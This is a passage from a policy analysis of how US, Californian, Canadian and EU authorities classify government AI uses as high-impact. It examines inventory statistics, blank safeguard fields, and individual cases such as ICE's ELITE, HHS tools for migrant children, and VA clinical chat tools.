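An agency is allowed to report 20 common commercial uses of AI collectively, and it can also overlook a high-impact use among them. If an office treats summarising case files as ordinary summarising, outsiders see only a single general entry, with no classification to question.

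The number of entries is also a poor measure of scale. A fraud model that scores every claim in a national programme counts as one use, and so does a tool that one office applies to 50 files a year. Agencies divide their uses differently too. Government Executive found 102 entries based on versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and an agency that lists an assistant separately for each task will have a longer inventory than one that lists it once.

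### Differences between agencies

| Agency | Uses listed | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Social Security Administration | 33 | 9 | 27% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security account for 86% of high-impact uses. Without Veterans Affairs, the government-wide share of AI uses that are high-impact would fall from 12% to 7%.

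Agencies' missions explain part of the variation. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, mainly because it began to include research and development. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that most of the agency's AI had not left the research or discovery phase, partly because safety standards for human spaceflight are strict. NASA first identified three uses as potentially high-impact but decided after assessing them that they were not. Across the government, science, administration and IT make up 44% of listed uses, and few tools for analysing satellite data or managing help-desk tickets make decisions about members of the public.

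The figure for Health and Human Services is harder to explain. Brookings found that 89 of its uses support health and medical services, but the department labelled only two uses high-impact, neither of them deployed. Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals, has 166 uses in health and medicine. Health and Human Services does more research, regulation and grant-making, so there is no reason to expect the two departments to have equal shares of high-impact uses. But it also runs public health insurance and looks after migrant children who arrive without their parents. It determined that 13 uses presumed to be high-impact were not, and none of the four uses it had flagged in 2024 kept a label that requires safeguards. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions for *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*, the source of these figures.

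Anex-Ries, who also raised concerns about the federal hiring memo, told FedScoop that the Departments of Health and Human Services and Homeland Security appeared to be using the phrase "a principal basis" as a workaround. He added that the justifications they publish are only two sentences long. OMB's list of inventory fields does not include the reasons for a determination, so the inventory rules do not require agencies to say more.

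Confusion about the American test could also produce low counts. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether an output is a principal basis for a decision. She thought it was much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is close to the Canadian test. An official who applies the American phrase in good faith may write the same thing in an inventory as one who wants to avoid the safeguards.

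A high count can also mislead, because an agency that applies the high-impact label too widely can look more diligent than one that classifies correctly. The high-impact uses at Veterans Affairs include a voice bot for its call centre. If the bot only answers routine questions and directs calls, the label is probably too cautious, though it would make sense if a mistake could keep a veteran from urgent care. Government Executive also found high-impact uses involving small satellites and the translation of science. The National Credit Union Administration, a small financial regulator, labelled five of its six uses high-impact.

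### Why the rebuttals do not give a rebuttal rate

Dividing the 110 rebutted uses by the sum of 110 and 445 gives 20%, which understates how often agencies rebut the presumption. Some of the 445 had no presumption to rebut, because agencies must also consider uses outside the 15 presumed categories.

Agencies may not have flagged some other uses that belong to a listed category. Read literally, Vought's memo allows this when AI plays only a minor part in the decision. Neither the 110 nor the 445 includes these uses.

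If, for example, 100 of the 445 high-impact uses are outside the listed categories that are presumed high-impact, agencies would have rebutted the presumption for 110 of 455 listed uses, or 24%. If another 150 uses belong to a listed category but agencies marked them simply as not high-impact, 260 of 605 listed uses, or 43%, would have avoided the safeguards. Finding the real numbers would require reading thousands of short descriptions and judging which uses fall within a category.

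In January 2026, Homeland Security gave 51 of its active AI uses the high-impact label, decided that 108 did not need it, and rebutted the presumption for another 46, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). For most of those 46, the department argued that the AI only supported a decision. Health and Human Services recorded only 13 rebuttals, but a lower count is not necessarily better. Critics can see from a recorded rebuttal which uses to question. A department that instead marks similar uses as plainly not high-impact will report fewer rebuttals and reveal less.

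The same uncertainty affects policing. Across the government, agencies labelled 130 of their 285 law enforcement uses high-impact. Some of the other 155 may be harmless office tools, and some are probably among the 110 rebuttals.

The labels also change during the year. Several agencies revised their inventories around the 3 April 2026 compliance deadline. FedScoop reported that some added detail and some removed the high-impact label. Removing a label could correct an earlier mistake, but it also releases the agency from the deadline.

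### Comparison with 2024

Published figures for the share of federal AI uses that needed extra safeguards in 2024 are either 13% or 16.5%. *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025), written by the federal chief information officer at the time, gives the lower figure, based on the just over 1,700 uses counted by January 2025. The total later grew to about 2,130, and Brookings found that 351 of them, or 16.5%, were labeled as affecting rights or safety. Such uses thus made up roughly a third of the increase. The share hardly changed in 2025 if the 2024 baseline is 13%, but fell by about a quarter if it is 16.5%.

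NASA's research uses explain some of the fall in the share of labelled uses. Without NASA, the 2025 share is 14%. The number of labelled uses rose from 351 to 445, but the total number of uses grew much faster.

The test also changed, because Vought's memo merged the two 2024 categories and narrowed the presumption's wording. A lower share could therefore mean that agencies adopted less consequential AI, applied a narrower presumption, or both.

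Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both years under the same agency and name. Of those labelled in 2024, 175 became high-impact and 32 lost their label, including nine that the Justice Department used in law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, the agency argued that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained the label for the first time. Agencies therefore do not seem to have used the new memo to reclassify their existing systems wholesale, although about one in seven of the matched uses labelled in 2024 lost the label.

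The matching traced only 207 of the 351 uses labelled in 2024. Agencies may have retired, renamed or removed the other 144. Some agencies do not give their uses permanent identifiers that would let researchers follow them. An agency that redefines a tool's task may also rename the tool, so the untraced uses could include more downgrades than the matched ones.

### Blank safeguard fields

AI Analytics also tabulated what agencies reported about safeguards for the 445 high-impact uses.

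| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

The inventories list an appeal process for only 16 of 445 consequential systems, but more may offer one. OMB required agencies to complete these fields only for fully deployed high-impact uses, so agencies could properly leave them blank for pilots and systems still in development. Even for a deployed system, a blank field might mean that the safeguard is missing or that nobody filled in the form. Agencies also first published their lists in January 2026, more than two months before the safeguards were due.

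Brookings provides a better measure because it looked only at deployed high-impact uses. More than 85% of them lacked some of the compulsory information, which is a serious failure of reporting. A use counts toward this figure if even one of nine answers is missing, so the figure does not mean that 85% lacked a safeguard.

A year earlier, Martorana had reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the uses affecting rights or safety, and independent evaluations for more than 70%. The 2025 file records a completed assessment for 37 uses, or 8%. Agencies probably did not abandon most of their assessments in one year. Friedler told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had published less about its risk management than in 2024. The department has nearly half of all high-impact uses, so its omissions alone could account for many of the blanks. Friedler said that it might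 still be taking the same care, but that she had less confidence in it.

### California's count went from none to six

Two successive California inventories gave very different results under the same legal definition. A 2023 state law requires the California Department of Technology to compile a yearly list of "high-risk automated decision systems". The law provides for disclosure and does not itself require human oversight. Like the federal memo, it relies on agencies to classify their own systems.

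The law covers systems that "assist or replace human discretionary decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect". These include decisions that materially affect access to housing, education, employment, credit, healthcare or criminal justice. To be covered, a system must produce a simple output such as a score, classification or recommendation. The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of AI that recommends to the deciding employee whether to approve a benefit, so the law covers systems that only advise an official.

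California's first inventory listed no high-risk systems. According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 of the 204 agencies the department contacted had replied.

Journalists and researchers quickly named systems that seemed to qualify. The news organisation CalMatters (2025) pointed to COMPAS, which the prison service uses to score prisoners, and to software that scored unemployment claims for fraud. The employment department paused benefits for 1.1 million people at the end of 2020 after using the fraud scores, and about 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate. The state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, said his department relied on agencies to report accurately and did not know which algorithms they used. Legislative staff had estimated that assessing a similar class of systems would cost hundreds of millions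 of dollars a year, which is hard to reconcile with a count of zero.

The second inventory, published in June 2026, lists six high-risk systems in use, one in development and one that a university had discontinued. The six include COMPAS and an unemployment fraud tool. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) describes how the department interviewed agencies about their answers, and KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the department credited this more thorough evaluation for the higher count. COMPAS had been in use for at least a decade, so the earlier answer was wrong for at least one consequential system. This is stronger evidence of misclassification than any of the federal totals, because the definition stayed the same and the agency reversed its answer.

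The interviews also led six agencies to withdraw seven entries, including traffic research tools, a cybersecurity product and security cameras whose AI features were switched off. The technology department agreed with each withdrawal, and most of these tools seem to have little to do with decisions about people.

But the department interviewed only agencies that had reported a high-risk system. An agency that wrongly answered "none" would not have faced the same questions, although it could still send in a late report. The method is therefore better at catching needless entries than missing ones. The department also asked whether a system's output fed an immediate decision or a "more comprehensive review process". An agency could use that distinction to exclude an advisory system that the law covers. The unemployment fraud tool was not excluded, although the employment department describes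 it as one of many factors.

The list also leaves out several state AI projects. KPBS noted that it does not include Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees, or the California State University's contract for ChatGPT. Whether they belong on the list depends on how staff use them. The law exempts the courts, the University of California, local governments and school districts.

### Canada's register and its impact assessments

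Canada keeps two public records. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced a list of more than 400 AI systems at 42 institutions, some dating to 1994. Departments also publish the Algorithmic Impact Assessments that the directive on automated decisions requires. The World Privacy Forum counted 22 of these by August 2024, compared with five at the time of the third review.

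*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register. It found that 86% served internal purposes, 44% were in development and 39%, or about 160, were in production. About a fifth used personal information, and almost a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used.

Subtracting the 22 assessments from the 409 systems does not give the number of missing assessments, because the two counts differ in scope and are 15 months apart. The directive does not cover a chatbot that searches office manuals, for example, or most systems from before April 2020, and systems still in development may not need a published assessment yet. The register also includes institutions outside the directive, such as the Canada Revenue Agency. An assessment can also cover a system that is not AI and so does not belong in the register.

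These reasons could explain most of the gap, but nobody can tell from the register how much they do explain. Das and colleagues describe entries for tools that score packages for risk and tools that highlight details for officers reviewing applications to hire foreign workers. The second kind, at least, seems to support decisions about people, yet the register does not record a system's impact level or link to its assessment. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the legal scholar Scassa recommended adding links to the assessments and recording whether a human oversees the system and at what point. She also observed that only some of the required assessments are on the government's open data portal.

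Each assessment states its impact level, but the government does not appear to publish a count by level. That count would show how many systems must leave the final decision to a human, which readers cannot work out from the totals of 22 and 409. The yearly compliance overview that the fourth review proposed could include it.

The register may also be incomplete, because only 42 of Canada's more than 200 federal departments and agencies contributed to it. According to the OECD, which tracks AI policy, officials assembled the first version from existing material, including the impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests. A system that none of these mentioned could easily be missing. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* sets a deadline of the end of 2026 for a second version.

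### The European Union

The EU has no comparable record yet, because the duties for Annex III systems do not begin until December 2027. Scassa mentions national registers that already exist in France and the Netherlands, and the Dutch one has 13 entries on policing, including face recognition and predictive models. These registers cannot show how often providers will use the Article 6(3) exception, because it is not yet in operation. The future EU database should provide a count of registered exceptions outside the sections closed to the public.

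## Individual systems that fell below or moved across the line

To judge whether an agency classified a particular system correctly, someone has to look beyond totals and compare the agency's description with other evidence of what the system does. For a few systems, that evidence exists in earlier inventories, internal documents, court testimony or briefings for Parliament.

### ELITE and the addresses of people to arrest

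Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that arrests and deports people, has used ELITE, a tool from the data analytics company Palantir, since June 2025. According to DHS's inventory entry for the tool, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, language models extract addresses from documents such as criminal records and warrants. The tool produces "enriched leads" that include those addresses. Officers decide which leads are worth acting on and share them with other offices.

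DHS presumed that ELITE was high-impact and then determined that it was not. It reasoned that the outputs are "limited to normalized address data" (addresses in a standard format), that officers check them before acting, and that enforcement decisions rest on the whole investigation.

Journalists have described a more powerful tool. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which draws on internal ICE material, procurement records and an official's sworn testimony, reports that the tool fills a map with potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each person and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. ICE uses it to find places where many people it might detain could be living. *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump’s Abusive Removal Campaign*, an American Civil Liberties Union article by Feng and Stanley (2026), quotes the user guide's description of "identifying and prioritizing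 high-value targets through advanced analytics" and concludes that the inventory appears to significantly understate what the tool does. It also cites testimony by ICE agents that the app shows how many people at a location have an "immigration nexus", a group that can include naturalised citizens.

Both descriptions could be accurate. The inventory covers uses of AI, and perhaps AI only extracts the addresses, while ordinary software draws the map and assembles the dossiers. The inventory entry does not mention the confidence score, so it is unclear whether AI calculates it. If DHS classified only the extraction step, it left out most of what makes the tool consequential. The European Commission's draft guidelines would not allow this, because they treat components that together materially influence a decision as one system.

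Even the extraction step can send officers to a stranger's home, if a warrant contains two addresses and the model picks the one where the person no longer lives. The officers' checks might catch the mistake, but DHS has not published how often they reject or correct an address. As with the benefit fraud score, which side of the line the system falls on also depends on which decision the agency examines. An address is rarely the reason for arresting someone, but it may be the only reason for going to a particular door. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* objects that confidence scores already direct enforcement towards whole neighbourhoods, which raises questions about warrants and probable cause.

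DHS's explanation is therefore plausible for a tool that only tidies up addresses. It is not adequate for the tool that 404 Media described.

DHS was using this kind of reasoning before the current memo existed, so Vought's 2025 changes cannot be the only cause of the narrow reading. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* found that, in its 2024 inventory, DHS often seemed to exclude a tool because a person reviewed its output. For example, DHS decided that a border surveillance system that distinguishes people from animals and vehicles did not affect rights because an agent looks at the result first, although the system is meant to start a process that can end in someone's detention. DHS had initially presumed that all its immigration uses affected rights, but it withdrew that finding for many of them after applying the principal-basis test.

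### Two tools for migrant children

The Office of Refugee Resettlement, part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), looks after migrant children without their parents. In 2024, the office was developing two AI tools that HHS labelled safety-impacting, which meant they needed extra safeguards. Neither tool has such a label in the 2025 inventory, although the second may have changed since 2024.

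The first tool handles records of family separations. When border officers separate a child from a parent, a legal settlement requires them to send the office certain facts about the parent. These arrive as free text, sometimes incomplete, and staff used to track them by hand. The AI sorts the text into fields and highlights any gaps. Under the 2024 plan in HHS's *Structuring and Validating Completeness of Case Data Information*, staff would do the final review and ask the border agency for anything missing. HHS also wrote that the data would "assist in the placement process", in which the office decides where a child will live.

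In 2025, HHS presumed the tool was high-impact but determined that it was not. According to FedScoop, the department reasoned that the tool is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points from scanned notices" and that its outputs are not a principal basis for a significant decision. The tool's core task seems to have stayed the same.

The lower classification is defensible. If the tool wrongly reports a gap, the result is an unnecessary call to the border agency, and a consistent check probably finds more gaps than the old manual tracking did. The error would be more serious if the AI filled a field with the wrong name, because the record would look complete and nobody would have a reason to call. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that the margin for error in such work is "extremely low" because of the children involved. HHS has not published an error rate.

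The second tool deals with "notices of concern", which are reports about the safety of children the office has released to a sponsor. The office was receiving hundreds a day and had too few staff to read them promptly. According to HHS's *Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions*, the 2024 version would extract data from the notices and recommend which ones staff should read first, though it would "not make decisions".

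The 2025 inventory lists a very similar use under a different title. HHS describes it as extracting data and checking that forms are complete, with no mention of priorities, and determined that it was not high-impact. Whether this was right depends on how the notices are now ordered. If 300 notices arrive in a day and staff can read 200, the order determines which 100 wait, and one of those might concern a child in danger. If the tool no longer sets the order, it has much less influence, and HHS had a good reason to lower its classification. But if staff now sort the notices using the fields that the AI extracted, the AI still affects which notices wait, even though it recommends nothing. The public description does not make clear which is happening.

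HHS may also have lacked a common standard for these judgments. In September 2025, its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* listed "clear metrics to evaluate potential high-impact use" among the things the department still expected to develop. The plan's section on determinations covers waivers, pauses and shutdowns, but includes no procedure for deciding that a use presumed to be high-impact falls below the threshold.

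### Scholarship essays and tips to ICE

An agency can also classify a use as not high-impact without acknowledging that the presumption applies, in which case it does not have to explain the classification.

HHS took this route with Scholarship Insight, a planned tool for two scholarship programmes for students entering health professions. Reviewers have to score thousands of essays, which delays the awards. *Scholarship Insight*, HHS's 2024 inventory entry, describes a plan to train generative AI on past essays and scores so that it can "do the first cut at scoring". HHS labelled the tool rights-impacting that year. In 2025 it described the same first cut but listed the use as neither high-impact nor presumed high-impact. It treated a companion tool, which would review documents to determine which sites may employ members of the two programmes, in the same way.

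A "first cut" could mean that the AI gives every essay a provisional score for a reviewer to check, or that it removes the weakest essays before anyone reads them. In the second case, its score would be the main reason for those rejections. The 2024 entry fits the first meaning better, because HHS promised to support human graders "without replacing human judgment". Even then, the use deserved at least a written explanation, because a scholarship is arguably a government benefit, one of the memo's listed categories, and the definition of high-impact AI mentions access to education. Kupor's office also presumes that résumé screening is high-impact, even though an official makes the decision, and scoring an applicant's essay is a similar task.

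HHS had not deployed the tool when it published the inventory, so no student had yet lost a scholarship because of the tool. The department could still change the label before launch. HHS has not published a reason for the label, so outsiders have little to dispute.

A second example, already in use, is the system that processes tips to ICE's tip line. A language model summarises tips from the public and sorts them into categories so that staff can act faster on urgent ones. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* classifies this law enforcement tool as not high-impact and does not mention a presumption. The memo's law enforcement category lists particular activities, and sorting tips may not be one of them. Yet the task resembles the ranking of notices of concern, which HHS considered safety-impacting in 2024, because in both cases software helps determine which reports get attention first.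 A misleading summary could also make an innocent person look like a suspect, at least until an analyst read the original tip.

### Homeland Security's July 2026 revision

In July 2026, more than three months after the deadline for safeguards, DHS published a revised inventory. The department filled in most of the missing information about its high-impact uses but also changed several labels. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the new version with January's.

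| Tool and user | Change | Reason given | Safeguard information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity, border agency | High-impact to presumed high-impact but determined not | None | Erased |
| Consular Consolidated Database, citizenship and immigration agency | High-impact to presumed high-impact but determined not | Search tool, not a principal basis for decisions | No longer required |
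| License Plate Capture and Analysis, ICE | Deployed to pilot, still high-impact | None | Erased |
| Answer Engine, Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Raised to high-impact | None | Added |

The safeguard entries for the border agency's identity tool were complete in January. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the agency "had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it".

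The new label may explain why the entries were erased, since OMB requires those fields only for deployed high-impact uses. The lack of a published reason for the new label is harder to excuse, because agencies must publish a summary of every determination. There may be a good reason, since the tool's name suggests that travellers use it to confirm their own identity, and the EU leaves such verification off its high-risk list. But a traveller whom the tool fails to recognise could be delayed or questioned, and the border agency has not explained why this is not a significant effect.

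DHS did explain its decision on the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use when screening visa applications. It described the tool as an advanced search function. However, the search includes face recognition to detect fraud. A possible match to someone with a different name gives an officer a reason for suspicion that a text search would not have produced. DHS's explanation is therefore open to challenge, but providing it allows critics to assess the decision.

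ICE's licence-plate tool kept its impact level, but its new label as a pilot could have the same practical effect as a downgrade. The tool helps investigators find vehicle movements and patterns they might otherwise miss. In January, DHS listed it as deployed, with its impact assessment, independent evaluation and fail-safe all unfinished, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. ICE therefore had to finish that work by 3 April, obtain a waiver or stop using the tool. By July the tool was listed as a pilot, and pilots can be exempt from the safeguards.

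The tool had been operational since September 2025, according to DHS. OMB defines a pilot as a use in "a limited test or pilot capacity", and the exemption requires limits on scale and duration. It also calls for people to be able to opt in or out when possible, which is impractical for drivers whose number plates ICE records. DHS has not said whether ICE reduced its use of the tool or whether the Chief AI Officer certified it as a pilot.

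Some evidence suggests that similar technology is widely used. Biometric Update's *ICE's license plate app quietly expands a nationwide surveillance web* reported that ICE officers were scanning plates with a phone app to retrieve a vehicle's travel history. Records from three states contained more than 4,000 plate searches with immigration-related tags. Nobody has established that this is the same tool, but if it is, "limited in scale" would be hard to defend.

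An innocent explanation is also possible, because DHS's stage labels were generally unreliable. The January inventory described a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in the water as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2024. It also listed ICE's real-time translation service as not yet deployed. The July version corrected the second entry, giving a start date of June 2025, so the public learned about a year late that ICE was using the service in immigration interviews.

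Classifications can also rise, as the translation service's apparently did. In 2024, DHS decided that an ICE translation tool then in development, apparently the same one, did not affect rights, partly because staff would not use it alone for material vital to someone's rights. DHS now classes the service as high-impact and has published its supplier, risks and mitigation measures. Bowman called the entry "what a good disclosure looks like".

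TSA's Answer Engine, a screening tool that went live on 11 June, was the only use that DHS raised to high-impact in the July revision. DHS marked an appeal process as not applicable, although Bowman argued that the tool could contribute to someone being refused travel or detained.

### Chinook and a definition that is not limited to AI

Staff at Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), built a processing tool called Chinook, mainly in Microsoft Excel, and first deployed it in March 2018. Chinook displays information from the department's case system in a form that officers can read more quickly. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), a briefing for Parliament, reports an efficiency gain of 18% to 30% in a sample of overseas offices.

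IRCC distinguishes Chinook from its automated systems. Its web page *Processing aids* describes Chinook as a tool without AI or advanced analytics. IRCC also says that Chinook has no built-in algorithms for making decisions, according to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* reports that Chinook has a "decision-maker module", but IRCC told The Logic that Chinook is not a decision-making tool and that officers must review every application.

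Because it lacks AI, Chinook would fall outside the American rule but not the Canadian one, which the Government of Canada applies even when a system only generates a summary for an officer. IRCC could answer that Chinook generates nothing, because it only rearranges information that officers already have. This argument is reasonable for a plain display but weaker if the tool directs an officer's attention in any way, and the 2022 briefing mentions keyword indicators. If a keyword marks an application for closer scrutiny, the tool contributes to the assessment, even if the software is simple.

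Chinook's age gives IRCC a stronger argument. The tool predates the directive's April 2020 cut-off by two years, so it stays exempt until the department significantly modifies it. IRCC has updated it several times and was testing a cloud version with the same functions. Moving it to the cloud would not end the exemption, but using it for a new group of clients could. The department's web page mentions plans to expand its processing aids to more types of residence application, so the exemption may not last.

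However, IRCC did not clearly keep Chinook outside the directive. The House of Commons immigration committee recommended more oversight, and by February 2024 the department was conducting an Algorithmic Impact Assessment of Chinook, according to IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024). It is unclear whether IRCC finished the assessment, and starting it does not prove that the department accepted a legal duty to conduct one.

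The same briefing separately covers the department's advanced analytics systems, which operate independently of Chinook and include models that sort visa applications by complexity. IRCC told Parliament that it routinely reviews these systems and that they align with the directive, whose requirements include an impact assessment. The department helped draft the directive, according to IRCC's *Digital Platform Modernization* (2022).

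For an applicant, the difference between the two may be small. A model might place an application in the complex group, and an officer might then read it through Chinook in a few minutes. Either step could affect the outcome. The law firm BCF (2024) asked whether the criteria for sorting and analysing files might bias officers who have so little time. Courts can also review whether a refusal was reasonable and the process fair, but a judge who reads the officer's reasons may not learn how the software presented the file. *Fair process* (2025), a thesis on IRCC's automated systems, argues that such systems change decision-making in ways that also affect judicial review.

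### Mobile Fortify, a covered system without finished safeguards

An agency can classify a system correctly without having the safeguards in place. ICE officers use an app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people in the field. An officer photographs a person's face, fingerprints or identity document, and the app sends the images to the border agency's matching systems, which return possible matches with biographical details.

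DHS classified the app as high-impact, which is plainly right because a false match could lead officers to detain the wrong person. But eight months after ICE began using the app, DHS's *Mobile Fortify* entry in the January 2026 inventory listed every safeguard as in progress, including the testing that is supposed to come before deployment. ICE had not yet identified the app's potential impacts because it planned to do so during the impact assessment, which was unfinished.

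This did not yet breach the memo, since agencies had until 3 April to put the safeguards in place. DHS's July revision filled in most of the missing information for high-impact uses, but Anex-Ries asked what had happened to those systems between April and July. Under the memo, ICE should have stopped using the app in that period if the app did not comply and had no waiver.

Another difficulty is that the border agency owns the matching models, and ICE did not train, test or evaluate them. Even if the border agency tested them thoroughly on clear airport photographs, the results would reveal little about their accuracy when an ICE officer photographs someone in the street at night. The app needs to be tested under those conditions, but each agency could assume that the other will do it. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* also points out that the inventory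 does not trace how a match passes into other systems and affects later decisions.

ICE did not complete all the safeguards required for Mobile Fortify on time, and critics can name each unfinished one and the date it was due. The problem with ELITE, if its critics are right, is that it was not treated as subject to the safeguards, so they first have to show that the safeguards apply.

Coverage can also lead to useful checks, as it seems to have done with ICE's Hurricane Score. This model rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond during their immigration cases. DHS classified it as rights-impacting in 2024. Eric Hysen, then the department's Chief AI Officer, reviewed it, and his team found that ICE was not testing it enough for bias. Further tests found no demographic bias, and ICE agreed to keep testing. ICE had retired the model by July 2026 without publishing an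 explanation.

### How far the cases can be generalised

These cases show that some agencies have left consequential uses without safeguards by citing human review, omitting the presumption or relabelling a tool as a pilot. How common this is remains unclear, because journalists and advocates picked most of the systems after noticing that something looked wrong. A random sample of entries might contain far fewer doubtful ones.

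The published entries also do not record what happened to the people affected. To find out whether ELITE sent officers to the wrong homes, an investigator would need to compare the addresses it supplied with ICE's arrest records. For the notices of concern, the investigator would need to know when each notice arrived, when someone read it, and what happened to the child in between.

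## What auditors found when they checked classifications

Auditors can get this kind of evidence more easily than journalists because they can question the officials who run a system and ask for internal documents. In the United States, each large agency has an inspector general, who investigates it independently of its managers, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress. Most of their reports on AI examine whether an agency has a complete list of its AI uses and a procedure for classifying them. In 2026, two inspectors general also questioned how an agency had classified particular tools.

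### A fraud model at the Small Business Administration

The Small Business Administration (SBA) piloted a model to detect fraud in the relief loans it had issued during the pandemic. In September 2026 its inspector general published report 26-15, on the agency's compliance with OMB's AI requirements. According to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026), the inspector general found that the pilot was missing from the agency's inventory. Managers said the use "did not qualify as high impact". The inspector general believed it did, noting that the model would be "potentially flagging loans as fraudulent".

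The inspector general has the better argument. Vought's memo lists detecting fraudulent use of government services among the uses presumed to be high-impact, and borrowers whom SBA suspects of fraud can face serious consequences. *SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud* (Smith, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the agency had suspended more than 150,000 borrowers over suspected pandemic fraud worth $10 billion. It is unclear how many of those cases, if any, began with a flag from the pilot model.

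The managers could point out that an investigator reviews the case later, but, as with the benefit fraud score, that argument ignores the decision about whom to investigate. The argument also belongs in a written determination, and SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses. The managers therefore seem to have given auditors an opinion rather than the result of a review.

Calling the model a pilot would not have justified leaving it out, because agencies must list pilots too. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of AI in small business programmes, SBA officials said that the agency had paused all its AI in March 2025 and that by April 2026 only seven pilot or pre-pilot projects were exempt from the pause. SBA published its first inventory in March 2026, more than five years after a presidential order first required agencies to do so. Officials told GAO that they could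 not determine why it had taken so long, and blamed missing records and staff turnover.

Bracken also describes a $300,000 contract that SBA signed with Palantir in January 2026 for a "Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp", and an expansion of the company's work in July. Nobody has publicly confirmed that this is the same project, but if it is, SBA expanded it without resolving whether the safeguards applied.

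The inspector general made six recommendations, and SBA agreed to all of them. Four concern general governance: convening the agency's AI board, publishing a strategy and compliance plan, updating older policies and writing one on generative AI. The other two call for processes, one to collect all AI uses for the inventory and one to identify the high-impact ones. None calls for reclassifying the fraud model. SBA could write a sound procedure, apply it to the model and reach the same classification as before, although it would have to give reasons.

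### Chat tools in veterans' healthcare

The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) found a consequential AI use without the safeguards for high-impact uses, even though the VA appears to be one of the most cautious agencies. It labelled 59% of its listed uses high-impact in 2025. According to Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026), it also recorded no uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be.

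VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) drew on interviews with leaders, internal documents and an application where staff shared prompts for two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Of the 135 shared prompts, 79 were clinical. Most of these were for drafting notes for patients' records, and 17 were for summaries. Staff chose which prompts to share, so the clinical share is not a reliable estimate of how much they used the tools for clinical work, which VA had no way to measure.

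VA had not classified either chat tool as high-impact, but it had given that label to Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the note. A doctor could paste a transcript of the appointment into a chat tool and get a similar draft, without the testing and monitoring that VA required for the scribe. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can go into a patient's record.

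After the inspectors issued an early warning in January 2026, a VA official told Nextgov that clinicians use AI only as "a support tool" and that staff always make the decisions about care. Staff also make those decisions when they use the scribe, so human involvement cannot explain why VA treated it differently from the chat tools. The chat tools have no standard prompt, so one would expect their quality to vary more, although VA could have argued that a purpose-built tool like the scribe needs more testing because more clinicians rely on it.

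The inspectors cited a study of AI-written clinical notes that found a fabrication rate of 1.5%, or about 15 per 1,000 sentences. Of these fabrications, 44% were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. A clinician who reads a draft just after seeing the patient may catch them, but one who relies on a summary of years of records is less likely to.

The review did not establish that the tools had harmed anyone. The inspectors found no mention of AI in the department's patient safety system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year. But the system had no category for AI, and staff could not identify which records AI had helped to write, so an error by a chat tool could have appeared there as an ordinary mistake.

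The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence. They said this use was not high-impact because they checked the output against the sources and AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. Their reasoning is sound, and it shows why a single label for a general-purpose product works badly. An agency has to classify what people do with the product, and staff can find new uses long after anyone has reviewed it.

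VA OIG made three recommendations but did not order a new classification either. The department accepted in principle the recommendation to define which clinical uses are permissible. It accepted in full the recommendations to consider whether the scribe's safeguards should apply to the chat tools and to monitor AI-related risks through its patient safety programmes.

### Uses that nobody had reviewed

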